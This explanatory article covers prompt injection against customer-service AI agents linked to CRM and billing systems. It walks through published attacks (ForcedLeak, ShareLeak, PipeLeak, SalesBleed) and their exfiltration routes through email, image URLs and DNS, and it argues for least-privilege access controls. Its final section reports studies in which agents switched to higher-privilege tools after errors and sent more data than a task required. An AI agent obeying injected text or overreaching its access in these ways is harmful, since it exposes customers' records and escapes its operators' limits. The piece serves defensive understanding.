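# Customer-service AI agents steered through a company's linked systems, and the access controls that limit the exposure

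## What a customer-service agent is connected to and whose authority it uses

A customer-service AI agent is a program that answers a company's customers in ordinary language and looks things up or makes changes for them. It is built around a large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and produces more text. The program runs the model in a loop, in which the model chooses a tool, receives the result, and continues until it has an answer. A tool is a function the agent may call, usually a wrapper around an API (application programming interface), which lets one program request data or actions from another. The tools connect the agent to the company's back ends, such as the order system, the billing system and the CRM (customer relationship management) system, which is the main store of customer records.

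Companies connect agents this way because answering most customer questions requires looking up a record. In 2026, the trade publication CX Today listed what such an agent might have permission to do: retrieve a CRM record, update an account, issue a refund, reach an order-management platform, send an email or text message, open a support ticket, or call an outside API. Each of these permissions is sometimes needed to help a customer. But the person in the chat may be a stranger, their words go straight into the model, and the model's output determines which systems the program calls and whose records it acts on. A hostile message can therefore lead an agent to use valid credentials to hand over data that the sender has no right to see.

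### A retailer with one service account

A fictional retailer has 200,000 customers and a support agent with five tools. One customer, Ana, has 11 records in the company's systems.

| Tool | Ana's own records | What the agent's login can read |
|---|---|---|
| Customer profiles | 1 | Every profile |
| Orders | 4 | Every order |
| Invoices | 4 | Every invoice |
| Support tickets | 2 | Every ticket |
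| Email | (sends messages) | Every message |

The agent logs in to every back end with a single service account, a credential that belongs to the software rather than the customer. This is the easy way to set up an agent because one credential makes every tool work for every customer. If Ana's 11 records are typical, that credential gives access to about 2.2 million records.

Suppose Ana logs in to the website and asks the agent where her latest order is. The following happens:

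1. The agent software assembles a block of text, the model's context. It contains the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the conversation so far and Ana's message.
2. The model processes the context and outputs the name of a tool, in this case the order tool.
3. It also writes the arguments, the values that the tool needs, such as a customer number.
4. Ordinary program code picks up this output, attaches the service account's credential and calls the order system's API.
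5. The order system returns a record, and the code adds it to the context.
6. The model runs again on the longer context. It either calls another tool or writes the reply to Ana.

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, define agentic computing as a model calling tools in a loop on behalf of a human user.

Nothing in the loop as described ensures that the customer number is Ana's. The model generates the number from the text it is given, like the rest of its output. The order system receives the request from the service account and cannot detect that the agent is talking to Ana.

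### One stream of text

The company's instructions, Ana's message and the contents of the order record all reach the model as one sequence of text. SQL injection exploits a similar mixing of commands and data. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for a surname, and the database runs them. The well-understood fix is a parameterised query, which sends the command and the surname separately so the database can never interpret the surname as a command.

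David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that language models, because of how they work, have no cure equivalent to the one for SQL injection. A database processes commands and data differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers can make an attack harder by marking off the untrusted parts or training the model to give priority to the company's instructions, but the marks are just more tokens in the sequence.

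In their survey of agent security, *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call the problem "instruction boundary collapse". Once the software has merged its sources into one context, the model cannot reliably identify where a sentence came from or how much authority its writer had. They also raise the possibility that the weakness is permanent, but they cite David C for it, so this is not really independent support.

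Prompt injection is text that exploits the weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the user types it. For example, someone might message the retailer's chat and get the model to ignore its standing instructions and look up another customer. It is indirect if the attacker hides it in content that the agent reads. An attacker might file a support ticket containing instructions, and the agent might open it days later while helping somebody else. OWASP is a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks. SC Media, a security news outlet, reports that in 2023 OWASP tied prompt injection closely to "jailbreaks", in which users talk a model out of its safety rules, and that by 2025 it separated the direct and indirect forms more clearly.

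Christodorescu and colleagues explain why injected instructions often look like legitimate ones. An agent is useful because it adjusts its task to what it reads. For example, it learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and it may find on opening one record that it needs another. They distinguish these adjustments from an attack by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. This distinction is especially hard to make for a support agent, because its job is to follow strangers' requests.

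### Who is asking, and what they may see

Through injection, an outsider can influence which call the agent makes. Whether that call returns somebody else's data depends on checks that are much older than language models. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authenticating as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorizing as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions, and so "the unit of accountability". When Ana types her password, the retailer authenticates her. Deciding whether she may open a particular invoice is authorization. At the retailer's back ends, though, the principal is the service account, so their logs will show the support agent reading an invoice, whoever asked for it.

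People easily confuse the two checks, as happened with a US Postal Service fault in 2018. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that an API built for bulk mailers let any logged-in user of the Postal Service's website request other users' account details. Morris (2018) added in *USPS Security Flaw Exposes Personal Data of 60 Million People* that users could sometimes change those details too. KrebsOnSecurity attributed the fault to an "authentication weakness", but by Saltzer and Schroeder's definitions it was an authorization failure, because the system identified the logged-in user without checking whether that user was allowed to see the requested account.

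The missing step was object-level authorization, a check that the requester may access this specific record and not only this type of record. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization*, a summary of the fault for developers, gives the example of a shop owner who may view financial information through an API. The owner changes the shop's identifier in the request, and the API returns a competitor's figures. The summary recommends taking the identifier from the server's own record of the login session and never relying on one that the client sends. In the retailer's loop, the agent is the client and the model writes the customer number, so a back end that accepts the number without a further check makes the same mistake.

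This flaw is very common. Auth0, which sells authorization software, notes that OWASP ranked broken object-level authorization as the top API risk in both 2019 and 2023. In CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), American and Australian security agencies traced several large breaches, none involving AI, to faults of this family. One breach in 2019 exposed more than 800 million personal financial files. The agencies explained that the flaw persists because each application has its own rules about who may see what, so no standard library can supply the check, and developers have to write it themselves for every request that touches sensitive data. Attackers, however, can automate the search for missing checks.

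### Authority from two sources

Saltzer and Schroeder's paper is also the standard reference for least privilege, the rule that each component should have only the access its current task requires. For instance, a program that prints delivery labels needs names and addresses but not payment histories. The agent needs one order record to answer Ana's question about her latest order, but it holds a key to about 2.2 million records, and it holds the same key when a customer asks about opening hours.

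Excess access becomes harmful when somebody else can direct its use. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, because it kept usage statistics there, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user supplied the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

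Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the user and the compiler's own licence, with no way to state which one it was using for a given file. The user supplied the file's name, and the system gave the compiler permission to write to it. In the retailer's loop, the conversation similarly determines which record to read, while the service account provides permission to read it. If a message leads the model to write another customer's number, the billing system returns that customer's invoice because the service account is allowed to read invoices.

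Hardy also pointed out that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission, for an unrelated purpose. Companies that connect agents to existing systems should probably worry about this more than they do. An invoice lookup that was safe under each customer's own login becomes unsafe when it runs under a service account, even if its code stays the same.

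David C adapts Hardy's term and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary deputy by making it keep its two authorities separate, while a model can't reliably separate the texts it receives. This seems right about the model, but the agent also includes ordinary code that attaches the credential to each call. The company can rewrite that code, for example to pass on Ana's permissions instead of the service account's.

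### What the outsider controls

In the threat model used here (the assumptions about what an attacker can do), an outsider controls only text. They can open a chat, perhaps with a genuine customer account, and write in any field the agent may later read, such as a ticket, an email or a delivery note. The company's code, tools and settings are intact, and nobody has stolen a password, bribed an employee, tampered with the model or planted a false tool description. Attackers do such things, but those attacks need other defences. The threat model also excludes agents that stray without any hostile text, as when OpenAI's models found and used publicly exposed credentials for four accounts on outside services, an episode CX Today covered. Limits on what an agent can reach would help there too.

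An attacker can do serious damage with text alone. David C's rule for estimating that damage is to suppose that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and APIs, and to consider the worst they could do. For the retailer, that means assuming that anyone who can open the chat window could read any customer's records. The rule estimates the maximum harm but not how often an attack would succeed.

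### Old faults within easier reach

In 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built an investment assistant that could show users their portfolios and transactions. The researchers built one version with each of two popular frameworks for writing agents and ran the same nine attacks on both. Most of the weaknesses were the same in both versions, and the researchers attributed them to insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe tools, not to the frameworks.

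In one attack, a user asked for a transaction by its number, and the tool returned it even though it belonged to another user. The request needed no special wording, so it is hard to distinguish from a legitimate one. For each of the other eight attacks, Unit 42's recommendations included both stricter prompts and content filters. For this one, it recommended only scanning the tool for vulnerabilities, because the fault was a missing check in the back end. The researchers wrote the faulty tool themselves and filled the database with invented users, so the test doesn't measure how many real agents have the same flaw.

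The missing check and a service account with too much access are both ordinary API faults, but an agent makes them easier to exploit. Someone attacking a conventional application has to find the API, work out its request format and send altered requests. An agent already has the tool descriptions and the credential, and it accepts requests in plain language. Christodorescu and colleagues, who collected 11 attacks on agent products, remark that attackers often need no deep technical expertise. An agent may also open a path from the public website to internal systems that only staff software used to call. The developers of those systems may have relied on that software to request the right record.

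Two things seem to be new. One is that text stored in a record, which a conventional order system would only display, can now change what the software does next. The other is that there is no fixed program to inspect. On a conventional website, a programmer can read the line of code that fetches the logged-in customer's orders and check that it is right, but an agent assembles its sequence of calls anew in each conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that this makes least privilege much harder to apply, because the access an agent needs depends on a task that nobody knows until the user types it. In their example, a developer asks an agent to comment on one issue in a software project and then to summarise it. Commenting requires permission to write in a single comment box, while summarising requires only permission to read.

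That difficulty is real for general-purpose assistants but smaller for the retailer. The company can't predict whether Ana will ask about an order, an invoice or a ticket, but it can still specify in advance whose data the agent may use because, leaving aside gifts and shared accounts, no question she could ask requires another customer's records.

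## How an outsider's text reaches the agent and directs its tools

An outsider who controls only text has to put it somewhere the agent will read it. The chat window is the obvious place, and researchers have had equal success with email inboxes and web forms. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's profile of Microsoft's platform for building agents, lists web chat, Teams messages, email inboxes, SharePoint forms and outside messaging services as sources of untrusted content. The entry point determines when the agent reads the text and in whose session. A session is the period in which a system treats requests as coming from one user, and an injected instruction can make the agent use any permissions it has in that session.

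### Entry points

| Entry point | When the agent reads the text | Whose session it is in |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Immediately | The sender's |
| Email to a support address | When the message arrives | Nobody's, because the agent runs unattended |
| Web form | On submission, or when somebody asks about the resulting record | Nobody's, or an employee's |
| Ticket or other stored record | Whenever a task leads the agent to it, perhaps days later | An employee's, or another customer's |

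In chat, the attacker sees each reply and can keep rephrasing. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reported that Capsule Security, a start-up selling protection for agents, had documented attacks spread over several messages, each of which looked harmless. A filter that checks one message at a time misses these attacks. The attacker also doesn't need a separate way to get the data out, because the agent puts it in the reply.

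A customer who emails the agent is not logged in. The agent works through connections that its builder set up in advance, and its only information about the customer is the email address and whatever the sender claims in the message. To receive any data, an attacker has to get the agent to send a message to an address they control.

Web forms often create records. Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature, for example, turns submissions from a form on a company's public website into CRM records of potential customers, or leads. Anyone can fill in the form without an account. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) describes an attack in which the submitted text can sit in the CRM until an employee asks the agent to process the lead. The agent is then working for the employee, who may be entitled to read every lead, so a check on whether the requester may see a record would pass. The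 harm comes afterwards, when the data goes to someone outside the conversation.

Support tickets work in much the same way. *Pwn the Enterprise*, the agent-security company Zenity's notes on its talk at the Black Hat conference in August 2025, describes two examples. Zenity found hundreds of mailboxes that automatically turn incoming email into tickets in Jira, a task-tracking system. When a developer asked a coding assistant to search the tickets, a hostile ticket took over the assistant, which then collected login credentials from the developer's machine. Zenity also found hundreds of public forms that create support cases in Salesforce. When a sales representative asked Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, about open cases, a planted case made it change the email address in every contact record so that the company's messages to customers would pass through the attacker's server.

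The Einstein attack changed records instead of reading them, which could do more lasting damage than a single leak. Salesforce replied that its engineers already knew of the finding and were working on a fix, but it closed the case without giving a date for it.

### The test on a replica of McKinsey's agent

In October 2024, Microsoft published a video about a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for client requests. For each request, it looked up the client's earlier engagements, worked out which consultant should handle the case, and emailed that consultant a summary, all without needing an employee to take part.

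*A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes a simplified copy of a customer-service agent that Zenity built. The copy started work when any email reached its inbox. It had a file matching customer accounts to the staff responsible for them, a tool for fetching records from Salesforce, and a tool for sending email. The researchers first confirmed that it behaved as intended, then emailed it as an outsider would.

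The model treated text in the attacker's emails as instructions from its operator. One email got it to send the names of its data sources to the attacker's address, and another got it to send the names and descriptions of its tools. The follow-up, *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), reports that the agent next emailed out the entire staff-assignment file, and then a list of Salesforce account records with all their available details. The agent sent each reply without human involvement.

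The file had only about ten rows, and Sharbat estimated that the same method could extract about 100 rows at a time. The CRM reply contained dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. According to *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025), the Salesforce system was a sandbox, a test copy separate from any company's live data.

Several missing checks contributed. The agent only needed to email staff to forward a request, but the email tool accepted an outside address. It also needed only one customer's records, but the query tool returned every customer's. Sharbat puts more weight on the inbox and advises builders to specify exactly which addresses can trigger an agent. That is good advice for an internal inbox but hard to follow in customer service, where the inbox exists to receive messages from people the company may not know yet.

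The test shows what the platform allowed, but Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own agent, which may have had restrictions that the video didn't show. Zenity also sells security for agents, so it benefits from alarming results. In an independent commentary, *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), Office 365 IT Pros said it was instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but still called Zenity's "sobering reading".

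Accounts of the test often cite a figure of more than 3,500 agents. Mitchell wrote that, according to Zenity, more than 3,500 public-facing agents "remain wide open" to similar injections, but *Pwn the Enterprise* says only that Zenity found that many Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Finding an agent does not show that it is vulnerable, and some of them may have nothing valuable to disclose.

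### Why hiding the tool list is not a control

The first two emails in Zenity's test returned no customer data, but they helped the researchers make the later ones more precise. Once the researchers knew the file's name, they could request its contents, and once they knew that a tool fetched Salesforce records, they could request all records of one type. A tool list also shows an attacker whether an agent is worth attacking. An agent that can query the CRM and send email may be able to deliver a customer list, but one that only searches help pages can't.

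Instructing the agent to keep its list of tools secret might slow an attacker down, but the model needs the tool descriptions in its context to choose a tool, and anything in the context can end up in the output. The replica even disclosed the name of an internal search tool that Copilot Studio agents use. Tools that come with a platform are the same for many of its customers, so an attacker can learn about them from one company's agent, or from their own account, and use that knowledge against another company.

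An attacker doesn't need a list of the agent's tools, because the agent accepts plain requests and chooses which tool to use. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents that researchers published in September 2025, the attacker's text went in through a web form. The Hacker News, a security news site, lists five steps in the attack, and none of them is an attempt to discover the agent's tools.

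Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975 that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers being ignorant of how it works, a principle they called open design. If the retailer's invoice tool returns any invoice to anyone, hiding the tool's name does not fix that fault.

### Microsoft's fix, and ShareLeak seven months later

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March and issued a fix on 24 April. It later paid Zenity $8,000 and rated the flaw critical. Sharbat writes that the original attack messages stopped working after the fix. Microsoft did not explain what it had changed, but Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier, a filter that tries to recognise injected instructions before they reach the agent.

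If so, the fix did not change the agent's access. Sharbat argued that filters cannot solve the problem because there are too many ways to phrase an instruction, and compared the fix to adding one malware sample to a blocklist. A company with a rival product would be expected to argue this, but the next disclosure on the same platform supports it.

On 24 November 2025, seven months after the fix, Capsule found a flaw in Copilot Studio that it named ShareLeak. The entry point was a comment field in a public form made with SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system. According to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026), the platform combined the form's text with the agent's own instructions. The agent then read customers' names, addresses and phone numbers from connected lists and emailed them to an outsider. Apart from the entry point, this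 closely resembles the attack on the replica. In both, the query tool read too widely and the email tool accepted any recipient.

VentureBeat reported that Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious in Capsule's test, but the data leaked anyway. Data loss prevention software, meant to stop sensitive information from leaving a company, did not block it either. The email went out through a legitimate Outlook action, and the system treated it as authorised.

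Microsoft confirmed ShareLeak on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026. It also assigned the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Capsule called this "highly unusual" for a prompt injection in an agent-building platform. Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. CSO Online reported that customers did not have to do anything. Neither its report nor VentureBeat's explains what the patch changed, so it is unclear whether Microsoft restricted the tools or improved the filtering.

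Claw Times, summarizing the press coverage, claimed that the January patch had failed to stop the leak. This looks like a misreading, because VentureBeat's report describes safety mechanisms failing during Capsule's test and does not mention anyone defeating the patch.

### Three disclosures about Agentforce

Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with its CRM. Three security companies published attacks on it within a year, and all three attacks began with a public form for new leads.

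| | ForcedLeak | PipeLeak | SalesBleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Noma | Capsule | Zenity |
| Published | 25 September 2025 | 15 April 2026 | 24 September 2026 |
| Data in reach | Contact details, sales pipeline, internal communications | Lead records in bulk | Whatever the query tool could read, typically including accounts and contacts |
| Way out | Image request to a trusted domain that had expired | The agent's email tool | DNS traffic that evaded the control on web addresses |
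| Reported to Salesforce | 28 July 2025 | Date not reported | June 2026 |
| Fixed | 8 September 2025 | Date not reported; Salesforce announced a fix after publication | 18 August 2026 |
| Known change | List of permitted web addresses | Human confirmation of agent emails by default | Closed the gap in the control on web addresses |

In the ForcedLeak attack, an employee asked Agentforce a routine question about a new lead, and the agent followed both the employee's request and the instructions hidden in the lead's description. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the attack could have exposed data ranging from customer contact details to internal communications.

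The data left in the web address used to request an image, which can also carry other information. Salesforce limited image requests to a list of approved domains, but the registration of one had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Salesforce's software still allowed requests to that domain because it did not check who currently owned it.

Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, dates Salesforce's acknowledgement to 31 July, three days after Noma's report. Salesforce recovered the domain and, from 8 September, enforced a list of trusted web addresses for its agents' output. Willison, in *ForcedLeak*, also describes the fix as a correction to the content policy followed by the Trusted URLs control. In an alert quoted by The Hacker News, Salesforce said this protected against data escaping "after a successful prompt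 injection". Salesforce therefore openly acknowledged that the control does not stop the agent from obeying hostile text or collecting the data.

Seven months later, Capsule's PipeLeak attack got data out by email, which the control on web addresses did not cover. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reported that the public form accepted any text from people who had not logged in. When an employee asked the agent to review the resulting lead, the agent fetched other leads and emailed them out. The employee saw no sign that data had been sent.

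Accounts differ on how much data an attacker could extract. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat that the agent "would just continue to leak all the CRM", but the demonstration that CSO Online describes used a lead-retrieval function to extract many lead records. This supports Paz's claim that Capsule encountered no limit on volume, but doesn't necessarily show that every type of record was exposed. Capsule announced $7 million in funding on the day it published the flaw, so it had a reason to make the finding sound as broad as possible.

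Salesforce acknowledged the injection but called the route for sending data out "configuration-specific", because customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected that the default was unsafe and that constant approvals would defeat the purpose of an agent. The second objection seems overstated, because a company could require approval only for email to outside addresses. The first is stronger, because many customers will never turn on a safe setting that is off by default.

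Salesforce later moved towards Capsule's view of the default. According to Claw Times, a spokesperson told VentureBeat after publication that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions. When PipeLeak was first disclosed, Salesforce had issued neither a CVE number nor a public advisory for it.

*Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in the third attack, SalesBleed, Zenity used DNS to evade the control Salesforce had introduced after ForcedLeak. DNS is the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Software normally looks up a name before it connects to a site, and the name itself can contain data, so stolen information can leave before any web page or image loads.

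In its demonstration, Zenity requested company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the agent's Query Records tool could read, which in a typical deployment includes accounts and contacts. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reports that an attacker could also use the same injection route to make Agentforce post phishing messages in Slack, a workplace chat system. Employees would probably trust a message from their own company's agent more than one from a stranger.

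### What the fixes left open

The known fixes for Agentforce all address how data leaves the system. Salesforce restricted web addresses, added a confirmation step for email and then repaired the restriction on web addresses. No published account of the fixes mentions Salesforce reducing what the query tool could read. Salesforce may have made other changes, since its statement on PipeLeak is vague, but the SalesBleed researchers could still query CRM records well beyond the lead that the employee had asked about.

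There are good reasons to start by blocking the channels through which data can leave. A platform owner can block a channel for all its customers at once, without knowing anything about their businesses, and an attacker can't use stolen data that never arrives. Deciding which records an agent needs is harder to do centrally. Salesforce's *Best Practices for Building Secure Agentforce Service Agents* assigns that work to the customer's administrators, who are responsible for data governance and for defining the agent's topics and actions.

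This approach is limited because agents can send data out in many ways, and a useful agent needs some of them. Blocking untrusted web addresses did not stop data from leaving by email, and the block itself had a gap. Other vendors have had the same problem. In June 2025, Microsoft patched EchoLeak, an email attack on its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three new ways to steal data from the same assistant through email, none of which required the victim to click on anything.

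Exit controls are even less help in customer chat. In the Agentforce attacks, the outsider was not part of the conversation, so the data had to leave the employee's session. Someone using the retailer's chat receives the agent's replies directly, and the retailer can't block those replies without shutting down the service. If the agent has already fetched another customer's invoice, its next reply may contain it. The retailer therefore has to limit what the tools can read.

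Such limits would also have reduced the damage in the employee-facing attacks. An employee asking about one new lead needs that lead and perhaps a few related records. If the query tool had returned only those, the injected text could still have misdirected the agent, but the attacker would have received little beyond what they had typed into the form.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

The attacks on the replica, Copilot Studio and Agentforce were researchers' demonstrations. Sharbat, CSO Online and Poireault report no theft by criminals using these flaws. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists Microsoft's January 2026 assessment of ShareLeak as "Not Exploited".

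One public record appears to contradict this. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, an entry in its AI incidents database, states that the ShareLeak and PipeLeak vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice". The entry names no victim and labels this text as AI-generated. The claim seems to be a misreading of Capsule's tests as real attacks.

Criminals stole data from Salesforce systems in 2025, but in the cases Mitchell describes, they deceived people, not agents. At Workday, a maker of business software, the attackers contacted employees and pretended to be from human resources or IT. At Google, they tricked administrators into installing a fake version of a Salesforce tool for importing and exporting CRM data. These thefts show that criminals will work to get CRM data, but not how great the risk from agents is.

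The lack of reported thefts through agents is only moderately reassuring, because such a theft could be hard to notice. In the PipeLeak test the employee received no warning, and in the ShareLeak test the email looked like authorised activity. VentureBeat advised companies with Copilot Studio agents that respond to SharePoint forms to search their logs for signs of compromise during the more than seven weeks between Capsule's discovery and Microsoft's patch.

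## How one request spreads across linked systems

The result of one tool call often contains the input for another. When the retailer's agent looks up Ana's latest order, the record includes her customer number, the delivery address, an invoice number and perhaps the number of a ticket about a late parcel. The agent can use these numbers to call the profile, invoice and ticket tools. Each call returns a record with more identifiers, so the agent can repeat the step for as long as its loop runs.

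The company usually wants the agent to follow links between systems. If Ana asks why she paid twice, the agent has to get from her order to the invoices and perhaps to a ticket. But an injected instruction can make the agent follow the same links, and some lead to other people's records. Suppose Ana ordered a gift for Ben, another customer, so the order contains his address. If the profile tool can search by address, the agent can find Ben's profile and use his customer number to open his orders, invoices and tickets. The agent could also reach another customer's records if a clerk had pasted that customer's order number into Ana's ticket by mistake.

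### Records as a graph

These links form a graph whose nodes are records. An edge runs from one record to another if the agent can use information in the first to make a permitted call that returns the second. A call is permitted if the back end allows it, regardless of the model's instructions from the company. The agent's reach is the starting record plus every record it can get to by following edges.

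Researchers use several similar graphs. In the permission graph of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an edge means that one party may access a resource. User A has an edge to A's calendar but not to B's, and the agent is a node with its own edges. The retailer has a problem because Ana, who has no edge to Ben's invoices, can talk to the agent, which has one. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in agents, describes measuring the "blast radius" of a malicious action as all the resources that a subject can access in such a graph.

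Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRaft*, drew a graph of tool functions instead of records, with an edge wherever the output of one function could supply data that another needs. They built four test agents from common workplace tools and checked the graphs by hand. The four graphs had 233 functions and 720 edges in total, or about three onward edges per function. This suggests that tools written for separate purposes connect readily, but it doesn't show how many new records a typical record leads to, since one call can return a whole list or nothing new.

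### How far five rounds go

Suppose every record contains three identifiers the agent has not used before, and the agent can use each one to open one new record. Starting from Ana's latest order, the agent opens 3 records in the first round, 9 in the second, and so on.

| Round | New records, at most | Total, at most | Total if the back ends return only Ana's records, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
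| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 27 | 40 | 11 |
| 4 | 81 | 121 | 11 |
| 5 | 243 | 364 | 11 |

After n rounds, the total is at most (3ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) / 2. At that rate, 13 rounds would cover all of the retailer's roughly 2.2 million records.

A request would spread more slowly through real records because identifiers repeat. Ana's invoice leads back to her order, her order leads back to her profile, and several orders may share an address. Most links among one customer's records lead to identifiers already found, so further spread depends on the few links to someone else's records.

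Other features of a system make the spread faster. If each call returns one record, opening 363 more records takes 363 calls, which a cap on calls would interrupt. A search tool that returns long lists needs far fewer calls. In Zenity's test on the replica of McKinsey's agent, a single emailed request produced dozens of Salesforce records. If the retailer numbers its customers consecutively, the agent doesn't need links at all, because the model can write the next number. This is called enumeration, and it lets the agent go from any customer's record to any other's in one step.

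The last column of the table matters most. If the back ends return only what belongs to Ana, for instance because each call carries her permissions instead of the service account's, the edges to Ben's records disappear and reach stops at 11. The wording of the prompt doesn't affect this figure, because hostile text can change which edges the agent follows but can't add one. The company can therefore work out the limit without predicting any particular attack. Removing the address search, by contrast, would close only the route through Ben's gift.

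### Why ordinary controls miss the spread

Many companies already restrict their agents' database access by role, but these restrictions are often too coarse. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, an article from the security company Trend Micro, Park points out that role-based access control determines which tables an agent may use, but not which rows within them. The retailer's agent needs the invoice table to answer Ana, so a table-level rule gives it every customer's invoices. Databases can also restrict access by row, but somebody has to write those rules.

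Park uses the term "return-to-tool" for attacks in which injected text makes an agent use its approved tools against the people it serves. In one scenario, text in a support ticket leads an agent to read authentication tokens from a database and post them in a public comment thread. In another, text hidden in a passport image makes an identity-checking agent disclose other customers' records. Park tried the passport attack on 13 models from four developers and reports full or partial success against nearly every developer's models.

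The article calls the ticket scenario "not hypothetical", citing a vulnerable database connector that was downloaded more than 100,000 times before Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, withdrew it in 2026. Many systems may therefore have been exposed, but the downloads are not evidence that anyone stole data from them. The agent's log would not establish whether a theft occurred, because each operation in it is routine and only the sequence is wrong.

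Filters placed in front of the model have a similar limitation. SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* (2026) describes an attack that Rein Security demonstrated on a large, unnamed retailer's shopping assistant. The assistant's search field filtered text less strictly than its chat window, and the assistant disclosed information about its tools. The researchers say they eventually ran their own code on the system behind the assistant. Rein argues that a gateway between the user and the model can't monitor the agent's internal tool calls or their order.

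Rein found the flaws on 12 March 2026 and reported them the next day, but the retailer had not fixed them by 16 July. The case is relevant because the attack passed through five stages, and a check on the chat window covered only one way in. The researchers did not access other users' data, so the case does not show an attack spreading from record to record.

### Agents that take more access than they need

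An agent can also widen its access with no attacker involved. One reason is that tools return whole records when the task needs only a field or two, and the model passes on the rest. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The file tool returns the complete transaction record, and the agent also sends the auditor the card number and security code.

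Researchers tested five existing agents, including the coding assistants Codex and Claude Code, on tasks that required reading data with one tool and sending some of it to a third party with another. In 759 of 2,337 completed tests (32%), the agent sent more data than the user had asked for or the task required. About 80% of the fields sent in those cases were unnecessary. The researchers wrote the requests to trigger these transfers between tools, so the 32% rate cannot be applied to ordinary use. A panel of language models also decided which fields were necessary, although it agreed closely with human reviewers on a sample.

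The other reason is that a model may choose a more powerful tool than it needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) introduced a test of this called ToolPrivBench. It has 544 scenarios from eight fields, including business, databases and healthcare. Each gives the agent a request and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. A higher-privilege tool might use administrator rights, affect more people, make lasting changes, skip a safety check or expose more data.

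Two language models and then human reviewers confirmed that any one of the six tools can complete the request, so the agent never needs a higher-privilege tool. The researchers define a choice as over-privileged if a lower-privilege tool would be sufficient at that moment and the agent has not yet ruled it out. In practice, they treated any lower-privilege tool the agent hadn't tried as still available.

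Each lower-privilege tool returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on its first use but worked when retried. In one scenario, a user asked for a student to be added to a biology course. The small model Qwen3-4B tried the normal enrolment tool and received a "service unavailable" error. It then switched to an administrator's tool that bypassed the checks on enrolment, although it had not yet tried two other ordinary tools.

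Six of the eleven models in the main test made an over-privileged choice in more than 30% of scenarios, including Qwen3-8B at 64.9% and LLaMA-3.1-8B at 55.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The range was similarly wide in the scenarios closest to customer service. In the business category, which includes e-commerce, rates ran from zero for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 61.8% for Qwen3-8B. In scenarios where the risk was exposing too much data, they ran from 1.0% to 54.5% for the same two models.

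Temporary failures made even GPT-5.2, a fairly careful model, more likely to use higher-privilege tools. It went straight to one in 5 scenarios, in another 13 after trying one lower-privilege tool, and in 35 more after trying two. Fewer scenarios remained unfinished at each stage, so the tendency grew faster than these counts suggest. Yang and colleagues think that repeated errors make a model less likely to persist with lower-privilege tools, but they did not establish the mechanism. At the retailer, an overloaded order system could therefore lead the agent to search across all customers, if it had a tool for doing so.

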